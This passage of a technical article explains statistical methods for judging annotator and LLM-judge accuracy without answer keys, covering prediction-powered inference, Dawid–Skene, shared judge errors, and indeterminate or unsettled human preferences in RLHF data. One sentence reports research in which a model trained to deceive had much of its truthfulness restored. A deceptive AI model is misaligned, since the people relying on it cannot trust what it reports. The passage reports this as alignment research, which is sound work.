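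The 200 expert labels alone would give a margin of error of 6.8 points. If the model and the experts disagree on 16% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a margin of 5.5 points. Weighting the two estimates by how well the model's labels correlate with the experts' reduces the margin to 5.1 points, about the same as 350 expert labels would give without a model.

The correction works only if the audited items are a random sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that prediction-powered inference is known to fail when the chance of auditing an item depends on the item in ways the correction can't account for. A developer therefore can't base the correction on a set of very clear gold items, because that would underestimate the model's bias on the other pairs. The bias can also vary with the assistant being judged. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge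 Estimation* (2026), uncorrected scores substantially overstated the accuracy of both assistants in one comparison. The most dependable results came from a weighted version of prediction-powered inference that estimated the bias separately for each assistant.

How many expert labels can this save? Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can stretch them by a factor of more than

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

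where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's labels and the experts'. This limit holds however many model labels the developer collects. They then prove that if the judge agrees with the ground truth no more often than the assistant gets things right, $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The factor is therefore at most two.

A strong assistant makes few errors, and a judge that is no better makes at least as many. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a judge flags all 100 along with 100 correct answers. The judge agrees with the ground truth 90% of the time, but half of its flags are false alarms, and experts have to estimate that share. The squared correlation between flags and errors, $\rho^2$, is 0.44 in this case, so combining 100 expert labels with the judge's flags is at most as informative as having 180 expert labels alone.

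The proof doesn't cover every use of preference labels. Its condition fails, for example, if an assistant wins 60% of its comparisons and the judge agrees with experts on 85% of them. But Dorner and colleagues still found small savings when they measured them. With GPT-4 judging MT-Bench comparisons, the savings factor stayed below two for every assistant. On a multiple-choice exam, it exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one or, in one test, when the judge gave probabilities instead of verdicts.

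A judge can save more expert labels if judging is much easier than the task itself. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the assistant could reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of up to four. The same mathematics applies to human annotators, so if the majority label of crowd workers is less accurate than the assistant they are judging, adding more crowd workers can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

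Prediction-powered inference also corrects only averages. In the example above, the developer learns that the new assistant wins about 62% of comparisons rather than 70%, but not which of the 10,000 labels are wrong. A reward model trained on those labels would still learn their bias towards the new assistant.

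## Estimating accuracy from patterns of agreement alone

An audit requires someone who knows the right answers. Statisticians can also estimate each annotator's accuracy without an answer key, using only who agrees with whom and how often.

The approach assumes that every item has a correct label, even if nobody can see it, and that annotators err independently given that label, which statisticians call conditional independence. For example, if response A is better, learning that one annotator wrongly picked B must not make it more likely that the next one picks B too.

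The idea comes from medicine, where doctors often have no perfect test to judge other tests against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates in patient records without knowing the patients' true condition. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, did the same for two tuberculosis tests.

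*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) argues that people who build language datasets should estimate annotator accuracy from patterns of agreement instead of using agreement coefficients. A coefficient doesn't show which annotator is more accurate or which labels to trust, and it can be low even when annotators are accurate because of the kappa paradox.

### Three annotators and three agreement rates

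Suppose annotators choose between two responses shown in random order, and annotator $j$ is right with probability $q_j$ whichever side the better response is on. Let $e_j = 2q_j - 1$, so that $e$ is 0 for a coin flipper and 1 for someone who is always right. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A_{12} = q_1 q_2 + (1-q_1)(1-q_2) = \frac{1 + e_1 e_2}{2}$$

Rearranging gives

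$$2A_{12} - 1 = e_1 e_2$$

One agreement rate can't separate $e_1$ from $e_2$. If two people agree on 68% of pairs, both might be 80% accurate, or one might be perfect and the other 68% accurate. A third annotator supplies two more products, $e_1 e_3$ and $e_2 e_3$, and three equations are enough to find three unknowns:

$$e_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}}$$

Suppose two humans agree with each other on 68% of pairs, and each agrees with a model on 74%. The products are 0.36 for the two humans and 0.48 for each human with the model. For either human, $e = \sqrt{0.36 \times 0.48 / 0.48} = 0.6$, which means an estimated accuracy of 80%. For the model, $e = 0.48/0.6 = 0.8$, which means an estimated accuracy of 90%, higher than that of either human.

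The same arithmetic works on published figures. On MultiPref, the dataset of text comparisons, alpha was 0.28 between two people and about 0.36 between a person and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For balanced two-way choices, alpha essentially equals $2A - 1$. If the MultiPref labels were of that kind and the annotators' errors were independent, the formula would give accuracies of 76% for the people and 84% for Gemini.

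These estimates are less precise than the agreement rates behind them. With 1,000 pairs, an agreement rate of 68% has a margin of error of about three points. The model's estimated accuracy would be 94% if the humans' true agreement rate were 65%, and 87% if it were 71%. If the humans agreed on only 60% of pairs, the formula would give the model an accuracy of 104%. An impossible result like this means the sample is too small or an assumption is wrong.

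The formula also gives the same accuracy estimate whether annotators make errors or have different preferences. The 56% agreement in the plastics study could come from participants who are each 67% accurate, or from a population that splits 67 to 33 on every pair. If the population is split, the hidden "correct" label is the majority preference, and participants who chose the other option have not made a mistake.

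### The mirror-image solution

The square root used to find $e$ can be positive or negative. If $e$ is −0.6 for both humans and −0.8 for the model, the products are still 0.36 and 0.48. The agreement rates therefore fit humans who are 20% accurate and a model that is 10% accurate just as well as they fit 80% and 90%. In the low-accuracy solution, every correct label is swapped for the wrong one, and collecting more labels can't rule this solution out.

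Only outside knowledge can show which annotators do better than guessing. Hui and Walter assume that the established test does, which they consider reasonable for any test of practical value. Knowing this about one annotator is enough, because the signs of the products then show whether each of the others does better or worse than guessing.

The assumption is usually safe for a whole dataset but can fail for part of one. If a developer applied the formula only to pairs on which every annotator preferred a dead link, it would rate all the annotators as perfect, even though they were all wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that the method can't distinguish truth from lies if too many annotators consistently give wrong answers.

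### How many annotators the method needs

The formula assumes that an annotator is equally accurate whichever label is correct. This rarely holds for medical tests, which tend to miss a disease and give false positives at different rates. Each test then has two unknown error rates, and the share of people with the disease is also unknown.

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent facts in the data:

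| Annotators | Unknowns | Independent facts in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Three annotators are therefore the minimum, unless there is another source of facts. Hui and Walter had only two tests but used them in two populations with very different tuberculosis rates, a school district and a sanatorium. Each population supplies three facts, and the six facts match the six unknowns (four error rates and two disease rates), provided that each test has the same error rates in both populations.

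Hui and Walter estimated that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 sanatorium patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, which is within the margin of error. This supports the method's estimates of missed cases but doesn't check its estimates of false alarms. Hui and Walter also say that assuming independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their tests were skin tests on the arm.

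A developer with two annotators could copy this design by using two sets of prompts on which a new model beats an old one at different rates. Without a second population, two annotators are too few. In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) had two language models sort code comments into six types of task and combined the results with Dawid and Skene's method. By Walter and Irwig's count, this means estimating 65 unknowns from 35 independent frequencies. When the two models disagree, the data can't fully determine which one to trust, so the answer depends partly on the algorithm's starting values.

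### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

With many annotators, some of whom have labelled only part of the data, no simple formula gives the answer. Dawid and Skene's algorithm finds it by going back and forth between the labels and the annotators:

1. Guess the correct label of each item, usually by taking the majority label.
2. Treat the guesses as true and work out how often each annotator gives each label when each label is correct. Also work out how common each correct label is.
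3. Use these rates to calculate, for every item, the probability that each label is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now weighting items by those probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose correct label is $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,y}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ gives label $y$ when $k$ is correct, then

$$P(z_i = k \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

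Here $z_i$ is the correct label of item $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave it. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the annotators err independently.

The two humans and the model from the first example show the algorithm at work. All three agree on 58% of pairs, one human dissents on 32%, and the model dissents on 10%. If each annotator has a single accuracy, the estimates change as follows:

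| Round | Each human | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Start, share of labels matching the majority | 84.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 89.0% |
| 2 | 80.6% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 89.3% |
| Final | 80.0% | 90.0% |

The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", initially overestimates the humans' accuracy because it first compares each of them with a majority vote that includes their own labels.

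The algorithm also estimates how likely each label is to be right. In this example, the majority label has a 99% chance of being right when all three annotators agree, 90% when one human disagrees, and 64% when the model disagrees. A developer could send that last group to an expert.

The most probable label isn't always the one most annotators chose. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators choose the first of two categories and a third chooses the second. The third annotator is much more accurate than the others, and 80% of items belong to the second category, so the first category has only an 11% probability of being correct. If the categories were equally common, that probability would still be only 34%.

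The algorithm also handles some bad annotators well. Someone who clicks the left response 90% of the time, whether or not it is better, has no effect on the result, because their labels give no evidence about which response is better. Someone who is nearly always wrong is as informative as someone who is nearly always right, because the algorithm can reverse their labels.

Passonneau and Carpenter tested the method on the meanings of 45 English words, with about 1,000 sentences per word and up to 25 crowd workers labelling each sentence. Trained students had labelled the same words earlier, and their agreement (alpha) was below 0.5 for 20 of them. For 42 of the words, the method still gave 80% of sentences a label with a probability above 0.99. Each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels.

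The savings are real, but the 0.99 figure should be treated with caution because it comes from the independence assumption rather than an answer key. Suppose 25 annotators, each 70% accurate, split 16 to 9 on a preference pair. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 99.7%, yet many people would call that split a difference of opinion. Passonneau and Carpenter note that they left out differences in difficulty between sentences, and that including them would have made their estimates less certain.

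Like alpha, Dawid–Skene can't be used on a dataset with only one label per pair. Each annotator doesn't have to label every pair, but the developer has to plan for more than one annotator to label the same pairs.

### When two annotators share errors

Suppose two models agree with each other on 95% of pairs, and each agrees with a human on 70%. The products are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. For each model, $e = \sqrt{0.9} = 0.95$, and for the human, $e = 0.4/0.95 = 0.42$. The formula therefore gives accuracies of about 97% for the models and 71% for the human.

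But the human might be 90% accurate and the models only 75%. If the human's errors are independent of the models', the human agrees with each model on 70% of pairs, as observed, because $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.7$. The models would agree with each other on only 62.5% of pairs if their errors were also independent of each other's. Their agreement could reach 95% if both were wrong on the same 22.5% of pairs, for example because both prefer longer responses.

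Further analysis of the same labels cannot decide between these explanations, because with two options in random order, the three agreement rates already determine how often each annotator is the odd one out. These rates are consistent with any accuracy for the human between 71% and 100%, with the models' accuracy falling from 97.5% to 70% as the human's rises. Assuming independent errors gives an estimate near the end of this range where the human's accuracy is lowest and the models' is highest.

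The error carries over to individual pairs. Both models disagree with the human on 27.5% of pairs, and on these Dawid–Skene would assign a 99.8% probability to the models' label being correct. If the human is in fact 90% accurate and the models are each 75% accurate, the human is right on 74% of these pairs.

Knowing every annotator's true accuracy wouldn't fully solve the problem. If the algorithm assumes that annotators make errors independently, two votes with 75% accuracy exactly balance an opposing vote with 90% accuracy, so it would treat both labels as equally likely. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a more extreme case with three annotators, where assuming independence makes the wrong label nearly certain even though the calculation uses each annotator's correct accuracy.

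Humans who share errors can make a better model look worse in the same way. In the earlier example, the people who all preferred dead links on 15% of pairs were 68% accurate, and the model that checked links was 83% accurate. Two of the people agree on 73% of pairs, and each agrees with the model on 58%, so the formula rates the people 84% accurate and the model 62%. Passonneau and Carpenter object to agreement coefficients because "two wrongs make a right" when annotators make the same mistake, but Dawid–Skene has this flaw too.

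Walter and Irwig faced this ambiguity in real data from three experienced readers, who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The method estimated that the first and third readers missed 24% and 25% of cases, and the second missed 36%. The second reader may be less skilled, but Walter and Irwig point out that the first and third may share errors. The estimates were also too imprecise to establish a difference between the readers.

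Four or more annotators provide more data than is needed to estimate their accuracy, and a statistician can use the extra data to test whether their errors are independent. Walter and Irwig warn that this test often misses dependence. When the test does reject independence, the cause may be something other than shared errors.

Even annotators who work separately tend to make errors on the same items, because they are all more likely to be wrong on hard ones. Suppose everyone is right on half the pairs and guesses on the other half. Their true accuracy is 75%, but the formula gives 85%. The error is much smaller when items differ less in difficulty. For the summarisation researchers, pooling equal numbers of the closest and easiest comparisons would overstate accuracy by only half a percentage point if errors were otherwise independent.

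For medical tests, Torrance-Rynard reports in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance* that the bias from dependent errors is often fairly small but can be serious when a disease is rare and the tests produce many false positives. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) also finds that the bias is generally small when dependence is moderate. These findings are less reassuring for language models, which have similar training data and can share many of their errors, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) indicates.

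### Anchoring the estimates with gold items

The simplest fix is to include some items with known answers, called gold items. The algorithm keeps their correct labels fixed in step 3 instead of estimating them. One annotator's score on the gold items is usually enough to rule out the mirror image, and comparing everyone's labels on them shows how often annotators are wrong on the same item.

This can take only a small number of items. In the second example, if the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on fewer than one pair in a thousand. If the models are instead 75% accurate and share errors, both are wrong on 22.5% of pairs, and an expert who checked 20 randomly chosen pairs would have less than a 1% chance of finding no shared error.

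The gold items have to be representative, because very clear pairs might contain none of the shared errors. An expert who shares the models' preference for long responses would also miss the errors it causes.

### Modelling the dependence

The alternative is to model shared errors. Balasubramanian and colleagues add a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly the two vote together for a given correct label. If this dependence is the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the weights account for redundant judges. Using six language models as judges, they improved on the classical methods in tests of relevance, toxicity and summary quality.

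*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a few hidden factors influence many judges at once. One factor is the quality of the response, and the others are confounders such as length or style. The method first finds which judges' scores still move together after accounting for all the other judges. It then separates links between particular judges from the influence of the shared factors. Finally, it identifies one shared factor as quality and uses it to estimate the correct score or label.

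They tested CARE on 12 datasets, using 11 to 20 small language models as judges. The largest improvement they report is on scores from UltraFeedback, where CARE's error was 26.8% lower than that of majority voting. Averaging the judges' scores was already much better than voting there, and CARE's error was 9% lower than that of the average.

The results on preference data are more relevant here. Accuracy in this table means agreement with the labels recorded in each dataset, and CARE-Tensor is the version of the method designed for discrete labels:

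| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 56.4% |
| PKU, better response | 70.1% | 55.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain majority vote on three of the five datasets, and about 15 points worse on two of them. It probably gave too much weight to judges that agreed because of a shared bias. CARE-Tensor beat both methods on all five datasets. The other version, CARE-SVD, did slightly better than CARE-Tensor on Chatbot Arena but worse than the majority vote on SHP and both PKU datasets, so a developer would need some labelled data to choose safely between the two versions.

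Dawid–Skene can still help find doubtful labels when judges share errors. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) examined a panel of 17 model judges on Chatbot Arena, where the majority vote was wrong on 34% of items. Among the half of the items that Dawid–Skene marked as most certain, the error rate was 22%. The paper's own method, which also tests whether verdicts change when the answer order or the instructions change, reduced this to 20%.

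Modelling dependence adds unknowns, so it needs more annotators than the basic method, and more than the three in the second example. It also needs some way to tell quality from a shared bias. By default, CARE treats the strongest shared influence on the judges as quality, so it could reward length if length influenced them more than quality did. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items when this assumption is in doubt, but then the method again needs some trusted answers.

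### Rewarding informative agreement

Peer-prediction scores use agreement to reward annotators for honest answers that nobody can check. In the version that *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) adapts, an annotator gains a point for matching a peer on the same item and loses one if their labels on two different items match. Someone who always clicks left scores zero on average, because they match the peer equally often in both comparisons. For balanced two-way labels, the average score is $A - \tfrac{1}{2}$, or half of $e_1 e_2$. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward an AI model according to how much its answer helps another model predict a third model's answer. They prove that if all participants start with the same beliefs, none can expect to gain by being dishonest when the others are honest. Training on these rewards restored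 most of the truthfulness that a model had lost when it was earlier trained to deceive. But the scores also reward shared errors. In the second example, the two models would score an average of 0.45 from matching each other and only 0.20 from matching the human, even if the human were the most accurate of the three. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) notes that the information peers share is only a lower bound on what they know about the task, and that the bound holds only if their errors are independent given the truth.

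## The case that many pairs have no correct label

Dawid and Skene's algorithm returns a most probable label for every pair, whether or not the pair has a correct one. If half of all readers like rhyming couplets and half don't, the algorithm will usually still label one of the two goldfish poems as better and count roughly half the readers as wrong.

Two arguments support the conclusion that many pairs have no correct label. One is that several labels can be right. The other is that an annotator may have no settled preference to report, so the label can't be right or wrong. People often confuse these arguments because both start from disagreement, but they call for opposite treatment of the data. A developer should keep both labels if both are right, and discard them or ask a better question if neither reflects a preference.

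### Several labels can be right

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that a text often has a range of reasonable interpretations, so an annotator who disagrees with the majority isn't necessarily wrong. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, applies this to language tasks in general. People agree much less on whether a comment is toxic than on whether a photograph contains a bird. They can also disagree on whether someone who is asked "Everything OK?" and replies that they're just mad at their agent means yes or no. In a study Plank cites, annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, and at least 20% of the items had plausible variation in their labels.

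Plank uses the term "human label variation" instead of "disagreement", which suggests that only one view can be right. Plank's term covers cases where annotators did their best and still differed because the item was ambiguous, they were unsure, or more than one answer was correct. It excludes errors caused by inattention.

This distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, and Plank lists separating mistakes from real variation as an open problem. Even if many pairs have no correct label, a label can still be wrong. For example, choosing a response because of a link that turns out to be dead is an error, although the rest of the comparison may be a matter of taste.

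### How a forced choice hides indeterminacy

A pair is indeterminate if more than one label for it is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that most studies can't detect this because they use forced choice, in which the annotator must give exactly one label. The alternative is to let annotators mark every label they consider reasonable. The paper calls this set of labels a response set.

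A response set that includes both responses means that a careful person could pick either, perhaps because one is clearer and the other more thorough. This is not quite the same as a tie, which usually means that the responses are equally good.

Suppose Ana and Ben compare 100 pairs of answers to cooking questions. On 60 pairs, they think only one choice is reasonable and agree on which. On the other 40, one answer is short and the other adds useful tips, and they think either choice is reasonable. When they have to choose, Ana takes the shorter answer and Ben takes the longer one. Their agreement rate is 60%, and if the answers appear in random order, their Cohen's kappa is only 0.2. But if they could mark every reasonable choice, they would give identical labels on all 100 pairs.

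Collecting more forced choices doesn't solve this. Let $\theta_A$ be the share of people who think only response A is a reasonable choice, $\theta_{AB}$ the share who think either is, and $f$ the probability that someone in this second group picks A. Then the share who pick A is

$$P(A) = \theta_A + f\,\theta_{AB}$$

If 70% of people pick A, all of these are possible:

| Only A is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Only B is reasonable | $f$ | Share who pick A | Share who find B reasonable |
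|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 30% | Not applicable | 70% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% | 100% |

People disagree about which response is better in the first row, while nobody objects to either choice in the last row. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows that infinitely many sets of opinions can produce the same forced choices. It also allows for careless mistakes, which add another unknown.

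### Why standard validation can pick the worse judge

Validating a model against forced choices rewards it for breaking ties the way people do. Suppose a developer uses Ben's labels to choose between two models. The first shares Ben's opinion on every pair but picks the shorter answer when either is reasonable. The second picks the wrong answer on 10 of the 60 clear pairs but, like Ben, picks the longer answer when either is reasonable.

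| Model | Matches Ben's forced choices | Matches Ben's response sets |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all clear pairs, picks short answers otherwise | 60% | 100% |
| Wrong on 10 clear pairs, picks long answers otherwise | 90% | 90% |

Forced choices make the worse model look far better only because Ben always breaks ties the same way. If he broke them at random, the better model would match him on 80% of pairs on average and the worse one on 70%, which ranks them correctly. Pairs with no correct label therefore do the most harm when the human annotators share a habit, such as favouring longer answers, that a model may or may not have.

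Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. They selected a model by its agreement with people's forced choices, then measured how well it did jobs a developer might give it, such as filtering out bad outputs or estimating how common they are. Models selected by standard methods performed up to 31% worse than models selected using response sets.

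Suppose, for example, that 30% of people label a comment toxic, and 30% of those who label it non-toxic would also accept "toxic" as a reasonable label. Then $0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 51\%$ of people find "toxic" reasonable. A developer who removes comments that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic should remove this one, even though 70% of people chose "non-toxic" when forced to pick one label.

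Models differ a lot in how they label such cases. In the earlier version of the study, when a model gave a summary an unfavourable fluency label, the chance that it also rated a favourable one as reasonable ranged from 10% to 53%. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this task on a measure based on forced choices, and choosing it on that basis added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

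These results show that validation can go badly wrong, but not how often it does. The human datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted a second label, and they tried a range of values based on the models' behaviour. Most of the tasks involved rating single texts rather than comparing pairs. The method also assumes that everyone who finds both labels reasonable has the same chance of picking each, which isn't true of Ana and Ben.

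The remedies take fairly little work. The simplest is to tell annotators in the instructions what to do when either choice is reasonable, for instance by adding a clearly defined tie option. If a developer already has a large set of forced choices, collecting both forced choices and response sets for a small subset helps. In the simulations, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for the whole dataset.

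### Scoring a model against the spread of human labels

If several labels can be right, agreement with a single standard is a poor way to score an annotator. One alternative is to compare a model's distribution of labels with the human distribution. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B. A model that gives A a 60% probability describes these preferences better than one that always picks A, even though always picking A matches the majority label every time.

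The squared error between the two probabilities captures this. It is $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$ for the first model and 0 for the second. A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(h \,\|\, m) = \sum_k h_k \log \frac{h_k}{m_k}$$

Here $h_k$ is the share of people who choose label $k$, and $m_k$ is the model's probability of choosing it. The penalty is large when the model gives little probability to a label that many people choose. Guerdan and colleagues found that this version was often better for picking judges than other measures based on forced choices, including the version with $h$ and $m$ swapped.

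One way to get the model's probabilities is to run the model repeatedly. Guerdan and colleagues ran each model ten times per item. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents how inconsistent model judges can be with themselves, so a single run may be a poor guide to a model's usual answer. But the variation between runs needn't resemble the variation between people, because a model could give the same answer every time on a pair that divides its users.

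Estimating how people divide on a pair is expensive because it takes many labels. On an evenly divided pair, the estimated share of people who prefer A has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points with 10 labels and about 10 points with 100. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 ratings for each of 150 prompts, or 15,000 in total. At $0.50 per label, 10,000 preference pairs would cost $5,000 with one label each and $500,000 with 100.

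Fortunately, a developer who only wants a model's average score doesn't need to know each pair's distribution precisely. If $q$ is the model's probability of picking A, $p$ is the true share of people who prefer A, and $\hat{p}$ is the share among $n$ annotators, then the squared error is on average

$$E\left[(q - \hat{p})^2\right] = (q - p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The last term comes from having few annotators. With three labels and $p = 0.6$, it is 0.08, so even a perfect model would appear to make errors. Subtracting $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/(n-1)$ from each pair's squared error removes this term on average, so two or three labels per pair are enough to score a model across thousands of pairs, though not to show which pairs divide people.

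Another option is to run the ordinary tests separately within each group of annotators, as Omar and colleagues did with AltRA-Test. This suits disagreements between groups, but it multiplies the number of labels needed. With ten groups and three labels from each, every pair needs 30 labels.

Annotators within a group may also still disagree. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful, while more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ratings. But annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. These figures understate how much of the disagreement the traits explain, because most of the variance was between prompts, as Li and colleagues note. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that people of the same age, gender and politics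 will prefer the same response.

### Annotators with no settled preference

Distributions and group tests assume that each label reports something an annotator actually prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, question this assumption. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training an assistant on preference data.)

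The argument draws on two older bodies of research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were almost uncorrelated. He concluded that these people had no opinion but answered anyway, and he called such answers non-attitudes. Later researchers suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

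The second body of research comes from psychology, where Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. Small changes to a question can therefore change the answer. For example, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. They may also choose one option in a direct comparison but score the other higher when they rate each separately. If this happens with AI responses, the same annotators could pick one winner in a dataset of comparisons and the other in a dataset of ratings.

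Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four categories:

| Category | What the label reflects | How to detect it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only the need to answer | Ask the same question again later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stood out | Ask the same question in different words | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
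| Measurement artifact | A failure of the process, such as misreading the task | Look for illogical answers on clear items, or answers that change with the order | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A settled taste or value | It passes all of these checks | Use it for training |

Consistency checks all miss one kind of measurement artifact. Suppose a user writes that their dog has died and asks what to do next. One response lists the practical steps and the other is mostly comforting. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative will pick the first, and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive will pick the second. Each will make the same choice again next week, and rewording the instructions may not change either choice. They might even agree on which response is more informative and which is more comforting.

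Finding these cases requires other methods. A researcher can interview annotators about how they understood the criterion, or use differential item functioning, a statistical test of whether particular items work differently for different groups. It also helps to replace "helpful" with narrower questions, such as which response is more accurate or more complete. The developer must then decide how much to weight each quality, but that decision is explicit.

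Repeated items can also mislead when either choice is reasonable. An annotator who picks at random in such cases will often contradict themselves and so appear to have a non-attitude, even if they would say every time that both responses are fine. Offering a tie option or response sets before testing consistency avoids this mistake.

### How often people contradict themselves in PRISM and PluriHarms

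Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two datasets that contain repeated or similar items. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. Of 683 pairs in which the same person had scored nearly identical material, 136 (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart.

Some of those 136 differences may be legitimate, because only 65 pairs had identical responses. In 44 of these, the responses also came from the same model. The researchers read these 44 cases and assigned each to a category:

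| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's question got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply that agreed with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

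The percentages describe only the cases in which people contradicted themselves, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. Ghafouri and colleagues also relied on judgement to classify these cases, calling an inconsistency a non-attitude if they couldn't think of any plausible preference about the content. They put all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic exchanges in this category. They see the link between content and category as evidence for their taxonomy, but they had used content to help assign the categories.

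The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This figure can't come from the same 683 pairs, since only 27% of the annotators in that sample had any inconsistency. It seems to come from a pool of about 44,000 pairs that the researchers matched by prompt. Many of those scores could be for different responses, and an annotator can score a good reply and a bad reply to the same prompt differently without being inconsistent.

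PluriHarms let the researchers test the effect of wording. Each of its 100 annotators scored how harmful the prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers found seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 comparisons after some exclusions, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of these (35.7%). But in four of the seven pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse than the other. The three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent are more informative:

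| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm scores | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across these three pairs, scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person scored one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute differences this large to constructed preferences triggered by the wording.

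The averages support this interpretation for the reactor prompts, since annotators as a group rated one version 15 points more harmful. But some of them may have seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" and "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". The evidence is weaker for the security prompts. Their averages were almost equal, so the wording didn't consistently raise or lower scores, and many of the same annotators might have scored a single prompt differently if they had seen it twice. This can't be checked, because nobody in PluriHarms scored an identical prompt twice.

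Inattention could explain some of the inconsistency in both datasets. However, Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and answered clear items consistently. This makes inattention a less likely explanation, though people can pass a few checks and still lose concentration.

A larger problem is that both datasets consist of scores, whereas a preference label is a choice. Someone might score a greeting 50 once because it is nothing special and 100 another time because nothing is wrong with it, without changing their mind about it. Annotators who pick between two responses have no scale to reinterpret. The closest evidence on pairs is the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Participants' "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. This suggests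 that many people have firm preferences about some pairs and hardly any about others.

### What happens when developers remove inconsistent annotators

A developer might drop annotators who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated this with PluriHarms. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above the midpoint. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the majority label for 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, while drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

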